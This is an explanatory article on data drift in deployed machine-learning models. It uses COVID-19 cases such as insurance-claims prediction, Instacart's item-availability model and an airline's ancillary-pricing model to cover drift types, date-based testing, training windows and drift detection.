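# Data drift in deployed machine-learning models: what the COVID-19 failures show about preventing it before deployment

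## What data drift is and why a held-out test does not reveal it

Data drift is a change over time in the data a deployed machine-learning model receives, compared with the data its developers fitted it to. The model's predictions can get worse, even though the model is unchanged, because the world that produces the data has changed. Drift happens without tampering, unlike adversarial inputs, which someone alters on purpose to make the model err. When the COVID-19 pandemic spread in early 2020, shopping, travel, hospital care and electricity use changed within weeks, but the models in use in those fields had been built before the pandemic.

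Most of these are supervised models, which developers fit to past cases with known outcomes. For example, a food-delivery app might use one to estimate how long a restaurant will need to prepare an order. The developers collect a few million past orders. Each has inputs, written x: the restaurant, the dishes, the hour, the day of the week, and the number of orders already waiting. Each also has an outcome y, called the label, which is the number of minutes the kitchen actually took. A fitting procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions are close to the labels on average. When a new order arrives, the app has x but not yet y, so the model estimates y.

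### The same-distribution assumption and the tests that share it

Let P(x, y) be the probability that inputs x and outcome y occur together. The training distribution is P(x, y) in the records used to fit the model. Machine-learning theory usually assumes that future cases are drawn independently from this same distribution. If so, a pattern that held across enough past orders will hold, on average, across future ones. Holzinger and Colletti (2026) note in *Drift Happens* that this assumption rarely holds in practice. Any difference between a model's training distribution and the distribution of the cases it is used on is called a distribution shift, or dataset shift. Data drift is a distribution shift that develops after deployment, either gradually or suddenly.

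Developers normally test a model before release by setting aside a random part of the records, say 30%, fitting the model to the rest and measuring its errors on the held-out part. Cross-validation repeats this several times, holding out a different part each time, and averages the results. Both procedures guard well against overfitting, where a model reproduces its training records in detail but fails on other records.

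A held-out test on randomly split data reveals little about how a model will perform next year. If orders from 2019 are split at random, an order from a rainy Tuesday in October can land in the test set while dozens of others from the same evening stay in the training set. The test therefore estimates the model's average error on orders like those of 2019, and adding more held-out orders from that year only makes the estimate more precise.

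A better test splits the data by date. The developer fits the model to everything before a certain day and tests it on what came later, so the test includes any drift that took place in between. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) compared the same methods on random and date-based splits of equal size, using eight industrial datasets, including one about restaurant cooking times. The random splits tended to overstate the models' performance, and they also changed the ranking. XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, lost part of its lead over simple neural networks when the test records came from a later period. A developer who chooses a model by its score on a random split may therefore choose the wrong one and expect too much of it.

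Academic practice made this hard to notice. Rubachev and colleagues reviewed 100 datasets from earlier benchmarks and judged that 53 might contain drift because the data had been collected over time. Only 15 had the timestamps needed to split them by date. *dashi* (2026), which presents a software library for describing dataset shift, also reports that random splits of medical data mix old and recent batches and can overstate how robust a model is.

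Developers who split by date also need to choose the period for the validation set, a third set of records usually kept for choosing between versions of a model. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) recommends training on records as close as possible to the test period, and choosing a validation period whose distance in time from the training data is similar to that of the test period. This raised scores by about 2.2% over the split in *TabReD*. A random split achieved the same average gain, but the spread of its scores grew by 154%, compared with 17% for the recommended split.

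Splitting data by date tests a model only against drift that has already happened, whichever dates are chosen. If the developers of a delivery app had tested its model in January 2020 on orders from autumn 2019, they would have learned only how well it handled an ordinary autumn.

### Three ways a distribution can change

The rules of probability allow two ways of writing the joint distribution, as Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, set out:

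P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

P(x) is how often each kind of input occurs, and P(y|x) is how likely each outcome is for a given input. In the other factorization, P(y)P(x|y), P(y) is how often each outcome occurs, and P(x|y) is how likely each kind of input is for a given outcome. Each of the three main types of shift is a change in a different factor.

Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) give examples from the pandemic in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*. They followed more than 1.6 million patients, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and fitted models to predict whether a patient would have a particular diagnosis, procedure or abnormal laboratory result in the next three months.

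**Covariate shift** is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(x), while the relation between inputs and outcome, P(y|x), stays the same. In 2020, visits to doctors' offices and emergency departments became rarer and telemedicine became more common. Ji and colleagues compared April to December 2019 with the same months of 2020 and found 781 inputs whose frequency had changed. If the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same, such changes do not harm a perfect model. But real models are less accurate where they had few training examples, and covariate shift can move many cases into those regions.

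**Label shift** is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same. The share of patients who had a colonoscopy within the prediction window fell from 1.2% to 0.8% in 2020, which Ji and colleagues classify as label shift.

**Concept drift** is a change in P(y|x), so the same input now calls for a different prediction. The claims data also suggest an example from the pandemic. Claims for diabetes fell in 2020 while prescriptions of metformin, a diabetes drug, rose. Ji and colleagues conclude that diabetes was probably as common as before and that patients were skipping routine visits. Suppose a model estimates from recent claims whether someone has diabetes. Before 2020, the absence of a diabetes claim was fair evidence that a person did not have the disease. In 2020 it was weaker evidence because more people with diabetes were skipping visits, so the model should have given the same input a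 higher probability of diabetes.

A cleaner case comes from the year before, when Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, stopped paying for a type of inpatient consultation. The share of patients with congestive heart failure who received one fell from 7.5% to 1.8%, while the share in the whole population fell from 0.52% to 0.35%. The fall did not reflect any change in the patients' hearts. A model from 2018 would still have used heart failure as a strong predictor of a consultation.

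Only a change in P(x) can be detected without labels, which is why many statistical drift tests use the inputs alone. The delivery app gets its labels within the hour, but a lender may wait years to learn who defaults.

The three types of drift are useful categories, but they rarely occur separately. P(y) is the sum of P(x) P(y|x) over all inputs, so it cannot change unless P(x) or P(y|x) changes too, as Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) point out in *Characterizing Concept Drift*. Khattak, Subasri and colleagues (2023) also say in *MLHOps*, a survey of how hospitals run machine-learning systems, that the types can occur together or lead to one another. In the pandemic claims, people's avoidance of clinics changed the inputs, the frequency of procedures and the meaning of a missing diagnosis all at once.

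Papers use the same name for different kinds of shift, so a reader should check the formula each name refers to. Bayram and colleagues use "prior-probability shift" for a change in P(y), whereas Webb and colleagues list it as a common name for a change in P(y|x). *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) gives "distributional shift" as another name for a change in P(y|x). *Distributional shift*, an entry by Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues in the handbook of the European research network TAILOR, defines the phrase as a change in the joint distribution and distinguishes it from concept shift. Some authors use "data drift" only for changes in the inputs, and in database work it can mean records that have gone out of date. Its broad sense, any shift over time after deployment, suits the pandemic best, because the people running models in March 2020 could seldom tell which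 factor had changed.

### A worked case of label shift

Label shift can make a model's predictions much less reliable even when the model itself has not changed. Suppose a hospital alarm for an infection goes off for 80% of patients who have it and stays silent for 90% of those who don't. Both rates are measured within a group, so they depend on P(x|y) and stay the same under pure label shift. But if the share of patients with the infection falls from 10% to 2%, the share of alarms that are correct falls from about 47% to 14%.

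| Per 1,000 patients | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the infection | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 80 | 16 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 47% | 14% |
| Share of all patients classified correctly | 89.0% | 89.8% |

Almost half of the model's alarms used to be for patients with an infection, but now only one in seven is. Overall accuracy has still risen slightly, because the model classifies healthy patients correctly more often than infected ones, and healthy patients now make up a larger share of cases. Another common score, the AUC, is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It has not changed, because it does not depend on how many cases of each kind there are. A hospital that monitored only accuracy and AUC would see no reason for concern.

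Strictly speaking, P(y|x) has changed here as well, since the same readings now imply a lower probability of infection. But pure label shift is special because anyone who knows the new prevalence can correct the model's probabilities without refitting it. For example, the odds that an alarm was right used to be 80 to 90. Multiplying them by the new odds of infection (2 to 98) and dividing by the old odds (10 to 90) gives 16 to 98, or a 14% probability that an alarm is right. Nobody can make this correction before deployment, because the new prevalence is not yet known.

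The colonoscopy example may not be pure label shift. Pure label shift leaves the best possible ranking of patients unchanged, so a new model should have little advantage over an old one in AUC. But Ji and colleagues found a large gap in AUC in 2020 between their 2019 and 2020 models. This suggests that the kind of patient having a colonoscopy had changed as well as the number, and that correcting for the new frequency alone would not have been enough.

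### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

Drift also varies in its timing. Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues give the example of an online shop's customers. Lockdowns caused sudden drift in their behaviour, unemployment and other economic trends cause gradual drift, and the seasons cause recurring drift, in which an earlier pattern returns.

Several authors divide slow drift further. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* defines incremental drift as a smooth change in the process that generates the data, and gradual drift as a period in which an old and a new process exist side by side. A kitchen that loses staff month by month drifts incrementally. A restaurant chain that replaces its ovens one branch at a time drifts gradually in this narrower sense, and a model that knows which branch has which oven could account for the change. Webb and colleagues found the informal definitions too vague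 to sort examples reliably and proposed measuring drift instead. Its magnitude is the distance between the distributions at the start and the end, and its duration is the time between them. Periods of drift may be separated by regimes, in which the process stays roughly stable.

What a test before deployment can show depends largely on the timing of the drift. Recurring drift is the easiest to detect, provided the records cover at least one full cycle. For gradual drift, a split by date gives a fair idea of the pace, as long as the pace holds. Gradual drift can still be missed in daily use, and *dashi* describes models whose performance declines so slowly that nobody notices until the next scheduled revision. A split by date reveals sudden drift only if the records contain a comparable break, and they contained none comparable to a lockdown.

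### How often models decline

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to count how often models degrade as they age. They tested four standard types of model (a penalised linear regression, a random forest, XGBoost and a neural network) on 32 datasets, which covered weather in Basel, waiting times at four outpatient facilities, departure delays at 15 American airports and the prices of 11 stocks. This gave 128 pairs of model and dataset. They simulated deployment 20,000 times, each time fitting a model to one year of data ending on a random date and testing it on data from a random number of days later. They divided the mean squared error at that later age by the mean squared error at the time of training, so a ratio of 1 means no change.

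Vela and colleagues observed degradation in 91% of the pairs. This figure counts pairs in which error grew with age, but it does not measure how much the error grew, and they give no cut-off for how far the ratio had to rise. They use a doubling of the error as a limit in one later analysis of two datasets, but they do not tie the 91% to it. They also kept only pairs with good initial predictions and only datasets without abrupt changes in the outcome, so the result concerns slow decline and does not directly apply to a shock like the pandemic.

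On the same dataset, the linear regression stayed accurate for years, while the neural network did well for about a year and then failed abruptly. A neural network trained on only three months of weather data had higher seasonal peaks of error than one trained on a full year. Vela and colleagues conclude from such contrasts that the ageing of models is a separate phenomenon, which drift may trigger but does not fully explain. They are persuasive that it is separate, since the choice of model clearly matters, but they go too far in claiming that drift does not fully explain it. If P(x, y) stayed constant, the expected error of a fixed model would stay constant too, whatever its design. The inputs, or their relation to the outcome, can change even when the outcome looks stable on a chart, and some models are more sensitive to these changes than others.

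Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle observe in *Tracking Adaptation Time* that a model's accuracy may fall because the model has failed to adapt or because the data have become harder for any model. Ji and colleagues separated these causes with a stricter test than comparing one model's error over time. They fitted one model to last year's data and another to this year's, ran both on this year's cases, and counted a shift only if the newer model's AUC was higher by a statistically reliable margin of more than 0.01.

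By that standard, 98 of 1,010 prediction tasks (9.7%) had shifted. The simpler before-and-after comparison flagged 72 tasks, but 35 of those had not shifted by the stricter standard, and it missed 61 that had. Colonoscopy was among the missed tasks. The 2019 model scored better in 2020 than in 2019, so it seemed to be working well, but a newly trained model would have scored far better still.

The 9.7% does not refute the 91%, because Ji and colleagues looked only one year ahead, in one field, and used a threshold for what counted as a shift. In 93.0% of the tasks, they also found at least one subgroup of patients for whom the old model was out of date. Of the 98 shifted tasks, 62 fell in 2020, which suggests how unusual that year was.

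Later studies mostly support the view that decline is common but varies widely in size. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) reports findings that models can remain effective for more than a year after training before a gradual decline makes retraining necessary. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) evaluates models of suicide risk with a measure similar to that of Ji and colleagues, comparing each model with a "newborn" model from the same year as the test data. Relative to the newborn model, a model fitted to pooled past records lost an average of 5.1% of its AUC after two years and 12.1% after eight.

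Holzinger and Colletti tested image and text models on data spanning decades. One task was to tell male from female students in American school yearbook portraits. The convolutional networks that scored highest within their training period, at about 93%, lost nearly 14 percentage points on later years. The model that declined least, a small and much less accurate network, lost 7. Models that sort scientific papers by subject mostly lost only about 3 points. In the yearbook portraits, the details that best separate the classes in one era, such as hairstyles, also go out of date fastest. Choosing the model with the best held-out score can therefore mean choosing the one that will lose the most accuracy on later data. Model size may explain part of the difference, as the smallest networks of several types also declined less than their larger versions.

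If models declined at a steady rate, developers could correct for it in advance. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tried this on news, scientific papers, satellite images and the same yearbook portraits, either by averaging the parameters of successive past models or by extending the trend in those parameters into the future. No method consistently beat using the latest model, and several often did worse. Only shrinking the latest model's parameters slightly towards zero reliably avoided doing harm. Their explanation is that without strong assumptions about how the data-generating process evolves, the future can differ from the past in any way.

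## Grocery shopping: Instacart's availability model in March 2020

Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, uses a model to predict which products its workers will find on supermarket shelves. In March 2020 stockpiling emptied many of those shelves within days, and the model was slow to adjust.

Instacart's customers order through an app, and a worker called a shopper collects the products from a supermarket and delivers them. The supermarkets belong to other companies, which usually told Instacart only once a day what they had in stock. In Best Practice AI's *Instacart predicts availability of 200 million grocery items every 30 minutes*, Instacart's engineers explain that products could sell out between updates, so they built a model to predict which items were available.

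### What the model predicted

For each product in each store, the model estimated the probability that a shopper would find it. It was trained on past orders, labelled by whether the shopper had scanned the product or marked it "not found". Instacart's patent application, *Predictive Inventory Availability* (Rao, Prasad and Stanley, 2019), lists possible inputs, including the time of day, the day of the week, the aisle, the product's popularity, and the time since a shopper last found the product or failed to find it. The time of day matters because, as Instacart explained, one store may restock lemons only in the morning and another several times a day.

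An item could be "not found" while still in stock. If a store moved its chips next to the salsa, for example, a shopper searching the usual aisle would miss them. The engineers wanted the model to predict these failures too, since the customer does not get the item in either case.

The app hid items with very low scores and suggested that customers choose a replacement for items that were merely doubtful. Instacart also used the scores to send shoppers to the stores most likely to have what a customer wanted. Rao and colleagues add that when a shopper cannot find an item with a high score, the app prompts the shopper to keep looking.

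Instacart gets a label only when someone orders an item and a shopper looks for it. When Instacart hides an item, it gets no orders, so the model could keep giving it a low score after the store has restocked. To fix this, Rao and colleagues propose asking shoppers to check items whose predictions are uncertain.

### What stockpiling did to the data

Customers who had bought toilet paper occasionally suddenly bought enough for months. Vanian (2020), in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, also mentions wipes, hand sanitiser, eggs and cheese. The shortages moved from product to product, from hand sanitiser one week to flour the next, according to Mark Schaaf, Instacart's chief technology officer, in Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic*. Orders were up 500% on the year before, and the average basket had grown by more than 35% in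 a month.

All the factors of the joint distribution probably changed together. The mix of products in the orders changed, which is a change in P(x), and shoppers found fewer of them, which is a change in P(y). The relation between the two, P(y|x), changed as well. Before March, if a shopper found toilet paper in a store one evening, another shopper would very likely find it there the next morning. During the stockpiling, customers could clear the shelf in between, so the probability of finding it was lower for the same input.

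Shortages also distort the records retailers use to forecast demand. Adulyasak, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Retail Analytics in the New Normal*, point out that when a product sells out, sales figures no longer show how much of it customers wanted. Instacart's availability model had an advantage because shoppers marked items "not found" when they couldn't find them.

Other retailers' models also went out of date that spring. Pressman (2020) reported in *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior* that at the clothing company Stitch Fix, where sales of leggings and similar clothes rose 350% in one quarter, human stylists had to make up for outdated recommendations.

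### What fell from 93% to 61%

Vanian reported in June 2020 that the "accuracy of a metric used to evaluate how many items are found" had dropped from 93% to 61%, starting in mid-March. By June it was back to about 85%. The quoted wording makes it sound as though the share of the model's predictions that were correct fell from 93% to 61%.

Progressive Grocer's interview with Schaaf, *Instacart Has Algorithms for Avocados*, instead reports a fall in the "found rate", which is how often an item is on the shelf where it should be. The rate was usually above 90% before the pandemic and dropped to 60% in late March. In Instacart's own interview, Schaaf also described a drop of nearly 30% in ordered items being found, but he dated it to the beginning of March. The figures are so close that Vanian's metric was very probably the found rate.

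The found rate does not measure the model's accuracy. Suppose the model gives each of 1,000 ordered items a 61% chance of being found, and shoppers find 610 of them. The found rate is only 61%, but the probabilities were exactly right. Instacart could also raise the found rate without improving the model, by hiding every item that might be out of stock.

The gap between the average score and the found rate is a better measure of the model than the found rate alone. Prescott, in *Instacart's Item Availability Architecture*, calls this gap bias. If the average score had stayed at 93% while the found rate fell to 61%, the bias would have been 32 percentage points. Neither Vanian nor Schaaf gives the average score for March, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from the model and how much from empty shelves. Instacart wrote in July 2023 that the discrepancy between predicted and actual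 availability had grown, so the model did get worse. But with so little in the shops, even a perfect model could have kept the found rate at 93% only by hiding much of what customers wanted.

The cause of the recovery to 85% is just as hard to identify. Instacart retrained the model during those weeks, but it also built a tool for retailers to set purchase limits and labelled scarce items as out of stock in the app. Adulyasak and colleagues date the waves of panic buying to March and November 2020, so the first had passed by June. Schaaf later said that the found rate was above 90% again, and credited replacements and early warnings to customers as well as prediction. Running the old and new models on the same orders, as Ji and colleagues did with insurance claims, would have shown what retraining contributed.

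### The first repairs

Instacart could respond quickly because its labels arrived quickly, often within hours of an order, as shoppers marked which items they found. Deliveries slowed, and VentureBeat reported that only about half of orders at the end of March arrived the same or the next day. The label for a prediction made at the time of the order might then take days to arrive. But shoppers were in stores every day, so the company always had current labels on what was in stock.

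The engineers' main fix was to shorten the history the model used. According to Vanian, they cut the training data from several weeks to at most ten days. Schaaf told VentureBeat that the model had used 30 days of history and now used one week, or in some cases three days. The accounts may differ because they describe different stages of the work, or because Schaaf meant the history summarised in the model's inputs rather than the set of orders used for training.

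The engineers also scored the items more often. Scoring means running the model on the latest inputs to get new probabilities, without changing the model. Vanian reports that Instacart went from scoring every three hours to every hour, while Schaaf gives the earlier interval as two hours. More frequent scoring helps when the inputs are out of date, for example when a shopper has just reported an empty shelf. It cannot correct the model when the relation it learned between inputs and outcome no longer holds. A delay elsewhere in the system also limited the gain, because new signals took several hours to reach the scores that the app used, as Instacart wrote in 2023.

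Finally, the engineers retuned the model's hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before fitting. In a model made of decision trees, these include the number of trees and how deep each tree can grow. The best settings depend on the amount of data, so it makes sense to retune after shortening the window. A model with many deep trees may suit several weeks of orders but overfit ten days of them.

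### How much of the past to keep

Once stockpiling began, the engineers had to decide how many old orders to keep. Rao, Instacart's machine-learning director, described this to Vanian as a trade-off between the amount of data and its "freshness".

Suppose shoppers look for an item twice a day, and the estimate is the share of recent searches that succeeded. The true found rate has long been 95%, then drops to 50%. Seven days later, an estimate from a 42-day window averages about 88%, because 35 of those days came before the drop. A ten-day window includes only three days from before the drop, and its estimate averages about 64%.

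The ten-day window gives a closer but noisier estimate. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is 9.7 points, compared with 3.1 for the 42-day window.

| Window | Searches | Average estimate after 7 days | Error from old data | Standard error | Standard error if the rate had stayed at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 days | 84 | 87.5% | 37.5 points | 3.1 points | 2.4 points |
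| 30 days | 60 | 84.5% | 34.5 points | 4.0 points | 2.8 points |
| 10 days | 20 | 63.5% | 13.5 points | 9.7 points | 4.9 points |
| 7 days | 14 | 50.0% | 0 points | 13.4 points | 5.8 points |
| 3 days | 6 | 50.0% | 0 points | 20.4 points | 8.9 points |

With both kinds of error combined (the square root of the sum of their squares), the 42-day estimate is typically off by about 38 points, the ten-day estimate by 17, the seven-day estimate by 13 and the three-day estimate by 20. The three-day window does worse than the ten-day window even though it contains no data from before the drop. The seven-day window is the best in the table only because the drop happened exactly seven days earlier. Without the drop, the 42-day window would have been best.

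The real noise is probably greater than these figures, because they treat each search as independent, and two shoppers who visit the same store on the same morning see much the same shelf. But Instacart's model learned from many items at once, so it did not depend on 20 searches for any one item.

Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, give the general form of the trade-off. If a model is fitted to the r most recent records, its error is at most of the order of

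√(ν/r) + rΔ

where ν measures how flexible the model is and Δ is the most the distribution can change from one record to the next. The first term is the statistical error, which shrinks as the window grows, and the second is the error from drift, which grows with it. The best window is proportional to (ν/Δ²)^(1/3). If drift becomes eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long, and the error that remains is twice as large. So even the right window does not restore the old accuracy while the drift continues.

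Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm works without Δ, which earlier methods needed in advance and nobody at Instacart could have known in March. It starts with the latest record and doubles the window until the longer window's results differ from the shorter one's by more than chance would explain, then uses the shorter window. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that its error bound is within a constant factor of the bound for the best window. The test is cautious, so the 14 searches since the drop in the example above would be too few to trigger it, though thousands of searches across a department could be enough.

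Developers can also keep old records but give them less weight. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Jeong, Johari and colleagues, 2025) shows when each common way of weighting is best. If chance error in the samples matters much more than drift, the developer should pool all the data equally. If drift matters much more, the best choice depends on how the drift behaves over time. It may be to put nearly all the weight on the latest period, or to reduce the weights exponentially with age, much as a Kalman filter does in electricity forecasting. The method improved predictions of taxi journey times and stock-market volatility. But it assumes that drift consists of many small random changes with a stable statistical pattern, after the developer has accounted for any identifiable break, such as the one in March 2020.

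Adulyasak and colleagues advise retailers not to discard all their pre-pandemic data. Many models need more data than a few weeks can supply, and much of shoppers' behaviour had not changed. People who bought hot dogs, for example, still bought buns. They suggest dividing the records into a period before the pandemic, periods of panic buying and a later steady period, and trying different proportions of each until the model performs well. This advice is reasonable for 2021 but was of little use in March 2020, when there was no later steady period to draw on.

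The same choice arises for much larger models. *PRAGMA* (2026) describes a model that the financial company Revolut trained on 25 months of customer records as a compromise between coverage and recency. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) recommends that language-model developers sample older text less often but not drop it altogether.

### Changing the thresholds without retraining

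Until a model has enough new observations for retraining to help, its owners can change how they use its scores. Instacart uses thresholds to decide which items customers can buy. A high threshold hides some items that are in stock, and a low one lets customers order items that shoppers will not find. Both mistakes reduce customers' trust in the company. Instacart found that customers whose orders arrived complete were twice as likely to order again as those with a low found rate.

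The label-shift correction from the infection example shows how far a threshold might have to move. Suppose the app should list only items with at least an 80% chance of being found, and that the fall from 93% to 61% was pure label shift. The odds of finding an item then fell from 93:7 to 61:39, so an item that the old model scores at 95% has a real chance of about 69%. To keep out items below 80%, Instacart would have to raise the threshold on the old model's scores to about 97%, which it could do immediately without a new model.

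A single threshold would still have worked badly, because stockpiling did not affect all products equally. It would have hidden in-stock bananas, which the old model scored at 96%, while listing hand sanitiser, which the model scored at 98%. Instacart therefore built a system with different thresholds for different retailers, places and product categories. Schaaf did not mention this system in the spring 2020 interviews, and Instacart may have built it after the first wave.

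Separate thresholds soon become hard to manage. In Prescott's example, an experiment with three models, three product categories, four retailers, two regions and eight groups of customers would need 576 thresholds. Instacart instead set one base threshold for each model and added a fixed adjustment for each category, retailer or other group that applied. The company later automated the adjustments, using data on what customers saw, what shoppers found and whether customers came back. In the simplest version, the adjustment for a group is its bias, the average difference between its found rate and its scores.

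### A model with three time scales

By July 2023 Instacart had replaced the old model with one that no longer relied on a single time window. The first of its three parts, the general score, estimates how often shoppers normally find an item. It averages the most local and recent set of searches that is large enough to be reliable. For organic bananas, one store's searches over the past seven days may be enough. A product that few people buy may require 180 days of searches from stores across the country. Most products are closer to the second case, because the catalogue is hundreds of times larger than the number of marks shoppers make in a day. For many of them, the ten-day window used in 2020 would have contained no searches at a given store.

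The trending part estimates how far an item's availability has moved from its normal level, using observations from the past half day to 30 days. It is an XGBoost model, like its predecessor, and its most important input is the general score. If the two scores differ sharply, the engineers can see that recent events, such as a run on paper towels before a storm, have changed the prediction.

The real-time part starts from the latest report on an item. If a shopper has just found the shelf empty, the system uses past restocking times to estimate how soon the item will be back. These reports quickly become less useful, so Instacart uses this part only for the roughly 1% of items with a report from the past ten hours. Those items also get a new trending score every hour, while the rest get one a day. This schedule cut computing costs by about 80%. Instacart says the new model did better than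 the old one in offline tests and live experiments, but does not say by how much.

The new system can also give the same item two scores. A customer who orders at night for the next morning needs to know what will be on the shelf after restocking, while a shopper on the way to a store needs to know what is there now. The old system used one score for both, so it could stop a customer from ordering something that would have been restocked in time.

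The three parts resemble the general formula Jeong and colleagues derive for weighting past data, which combines an equal weight for all periods, extra weight for the latest period, and weights that decline with age. This design lets Instacart react to a shortage sooner while keeping the long history it needs for rarely bought products. But Instacart still has to wait for the first shoppers to come back without the item.

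Later disruptions caused similar but smaller problems. The share of orders cancelled because items were out of stock spiked after floods in New York and after shortages of baby formula and tampons. Prescott writes that when the found rate for baby formula fell, the team changed the adjustment for that category and left the other thresholds unchanged.

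## Air travel: an airline's model for pricing extras

Airlines sell optional extras (ancillaries), such as checked bags, seat upgrades and meals. In *Distribution Shift in Airline Customer Behavior during COVID-19*, Garg, Shukla and colleagues (2021) studied a model that helped an international airline price these extras by predicting whether a customer would buy one. The published figures measure the model's own performance, whereas Instacart's reflected what was in stock as much as how well the model worked.

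The developers of the airline's pricing model trained it on bookings from March to December 2019, and Garg and colleagues tracked its AUC from January 2020 to April 2021. The AUC fell from about 0.75 in training to 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The model had passed K-fold cross-validation, but only on bookings from 2019.

### From a purchase probability to a price

*Dynamic Pricing for Airline Ancillaries with Customer Context* (Shukla, Kolbeinsson and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier models from the same research group and the same vendor, Deepair. The model that failed in 2020 may or may not have been one of these, but it was used for the same purpose.

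The earlier models used more than 30 inputs, including the route, the departure time and the size of the group. One version tries every permitted price P and picks the one with the highest expected revenue, P × f(x, P), where f is the estimated probability that a customer with inputs x buys at that price. Suppose f is 6% at $30 and 10% at $20. The expected revenue per offer is $1.80 at $30 and $2.00 at $20, so the system offers $20. If only 7% of such customers buy at $20, the airline earns an average of $1.40 per offer, less than the $1.80 expected at $30.

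The model that Shukla and colleagues tested on live customers was weak, with an AUC of only 0.57, but it earned 10% more per offer than prices set by staff. They also tested random discounts, which sold more extras than the staff's prices but earned 23% less per offer. A model with an AUC of 0.5 targets discounts no better than chance, so the random discounts roughly indicate what such a failure could cost. Garg and colleagues do not report the actual cost.

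### Five inputs that moved

Garg and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing five of the inputs in bookings from before March 2020 with the same inputs in later bookings, and found that all five had shifted.

| Input | Change during the pandemic | Garg and colleagues' explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Days booked ahead | Fewer | Customers were unsure whether they could travel |
| Length of stay | Towards zero | Essential journeys replaced holidays and business trips |
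| Group size | Towards one | People travelled alone |
| Flight duration | Shorter | The airline moved to shorter routes |
| One-way or return | More one-way | Essential journeys again |

The table contains less independent evidence than it seems to. The data record a one-way ticket as a stay of zero days, so a rise in one-way tickets changes two inputs at once. Flight duration depends on which routes the airline flew. When it cancelled long routes, the customers who used them disappeared from the data whether or not they still wanted to travel.

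Industry figures also show a shift to late booking. According to *Airlines have little visibility of demand for the Northern Winter season* (2020), a note from the airlines' trade association IATA, the share of passengers who booked at most three days ahead rose from 18% in May 2019 to 41% in May 2020, and the share who booked more than 20 days ahead fell from 49% to 29%.

But booking times did not shift in the same direction everywhere. Gupta (2021), in *Machine learning models for reliable airline ancillary pricing*, a thesis from the same university and under the same adviser, found more one-way and solo travel, as Garg and colleagues did, but also more advance bookings. Gupta may have studied another airline or another period. Markets also differed. Amadeus' *APAC travel market buoyed by last minute bookings* reports that most Asia-Pacific markets moved towards later booking of domestic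 flights, while in Malaysia the average lead time rose from 28 days to 51. The change also lasted longer in some places. In April 2021, 49% of domestic passengers worldwide still booked within a week of travel, compared with 38% two years earlier, but IATA's *Late booking behavior is still widespread in domestic travel* (2021) reports that China and the United States were almost back to normal. If an airline had added extra last-minute bookings to its training data in 2019, the data would have matched what happened in only some markets.

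### Who travelled and what they bought

The AUC can fall because the mix of customers changes (covariate shift) or because how likely each kind is to buy changes (concept drift). In a made-up example, an airline has two kinds of customer, and its model always scores families on return trips above everyone else.

| | Share of families | Families who buy | Others who buy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
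| 2019 | 40% | 20% | 2% | 0.76 |
| Only the mix changes | 5% | 20% | 2% | 0.65 |
| Only behaviour changes | 40% | 5% | 5% | 0.50 |

In the middle row, what the model learned about each group is still correct. It ranks less well because nearly everyone now belongs to one group, and it cannot distinguish between members of that group. In the last row, the mix of groups is the same as before, but the groups no longer differ from each other.

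A fall to 0.5 therefore points towards concept drift, provided that customers still differed in ways the model had used. It isn't proof, because a model with 30 inputs can also fail on combinations of values that were rare in its training data, even if customers of each kind behave as they always did.

The workshop abstract for *Distribution Shift in Airline Customer Behavior during COVID-19* describes the task as detecting covariate shift, and the revised paper adds concept drift. Garg and colleagues tested for each kind of shift with a separate method. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) give buying behaviour before, during and after the pandemic as an example of concept drift, but they don't argue for that classification.

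### Fast Generalized Subset Scan

To detect changes in P(x), they used a method from *Fast Generalized Subset Scan for Anomalous Pattern Detection* (McFowland, Speakman and Neill, 2013). The method needs no labels and looks for groups of records that are each slightly odd in the same way. Customs inspection was among its intended uses. A single heavy crate of pineapples means little, but several from the same country may mean that someone has hollowed out the fruit and filled it with drugs.

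1. Fit a Bayesian network to the old records. This is a model of how likely each value of an input is, given the values of related inputs, for example how often a group of four books one-way.
2. Use the network to compute the probability of every value in every new record.
3. Rank each probability among those of the old records. If only 3% of old records had a value this improbable, its p-value is about 0.03. When nothing has changed, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1.
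4. Score sets of records and inputs by their excess of low p-values.
5. Search for the set with the highest score, and compare it with the best scores from artificial datasets in which nothing has changed.

Garg and colleagues used the Berk-Jones score. For a set with N p-values, of which N_α are below a threshold α, it is

N × [x log(x/α) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − α))], with x = N_α/N

and the method takes the highest value over a range of thresholds. If 20 of 100 p-values are below 0.05, where chance would give 5, the score is about 14. If 2 of 10 are, it is 1.4. The proportion is the same, but the larger set is much stronger evidence.

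The search is the hard part because 1,000 bookings can form 2^1000 different sets. McFowland and colleagues proved that, for a given threshold and choice of inputs, the best set always consists of the k bookings with the most low p-values, for some k. The method therefore sorts the bookings by their number of low p-values and checks only 1,000 sets. It then chooses the inputs in the same way, and alternates between bookings and inputs until the score stops rising.

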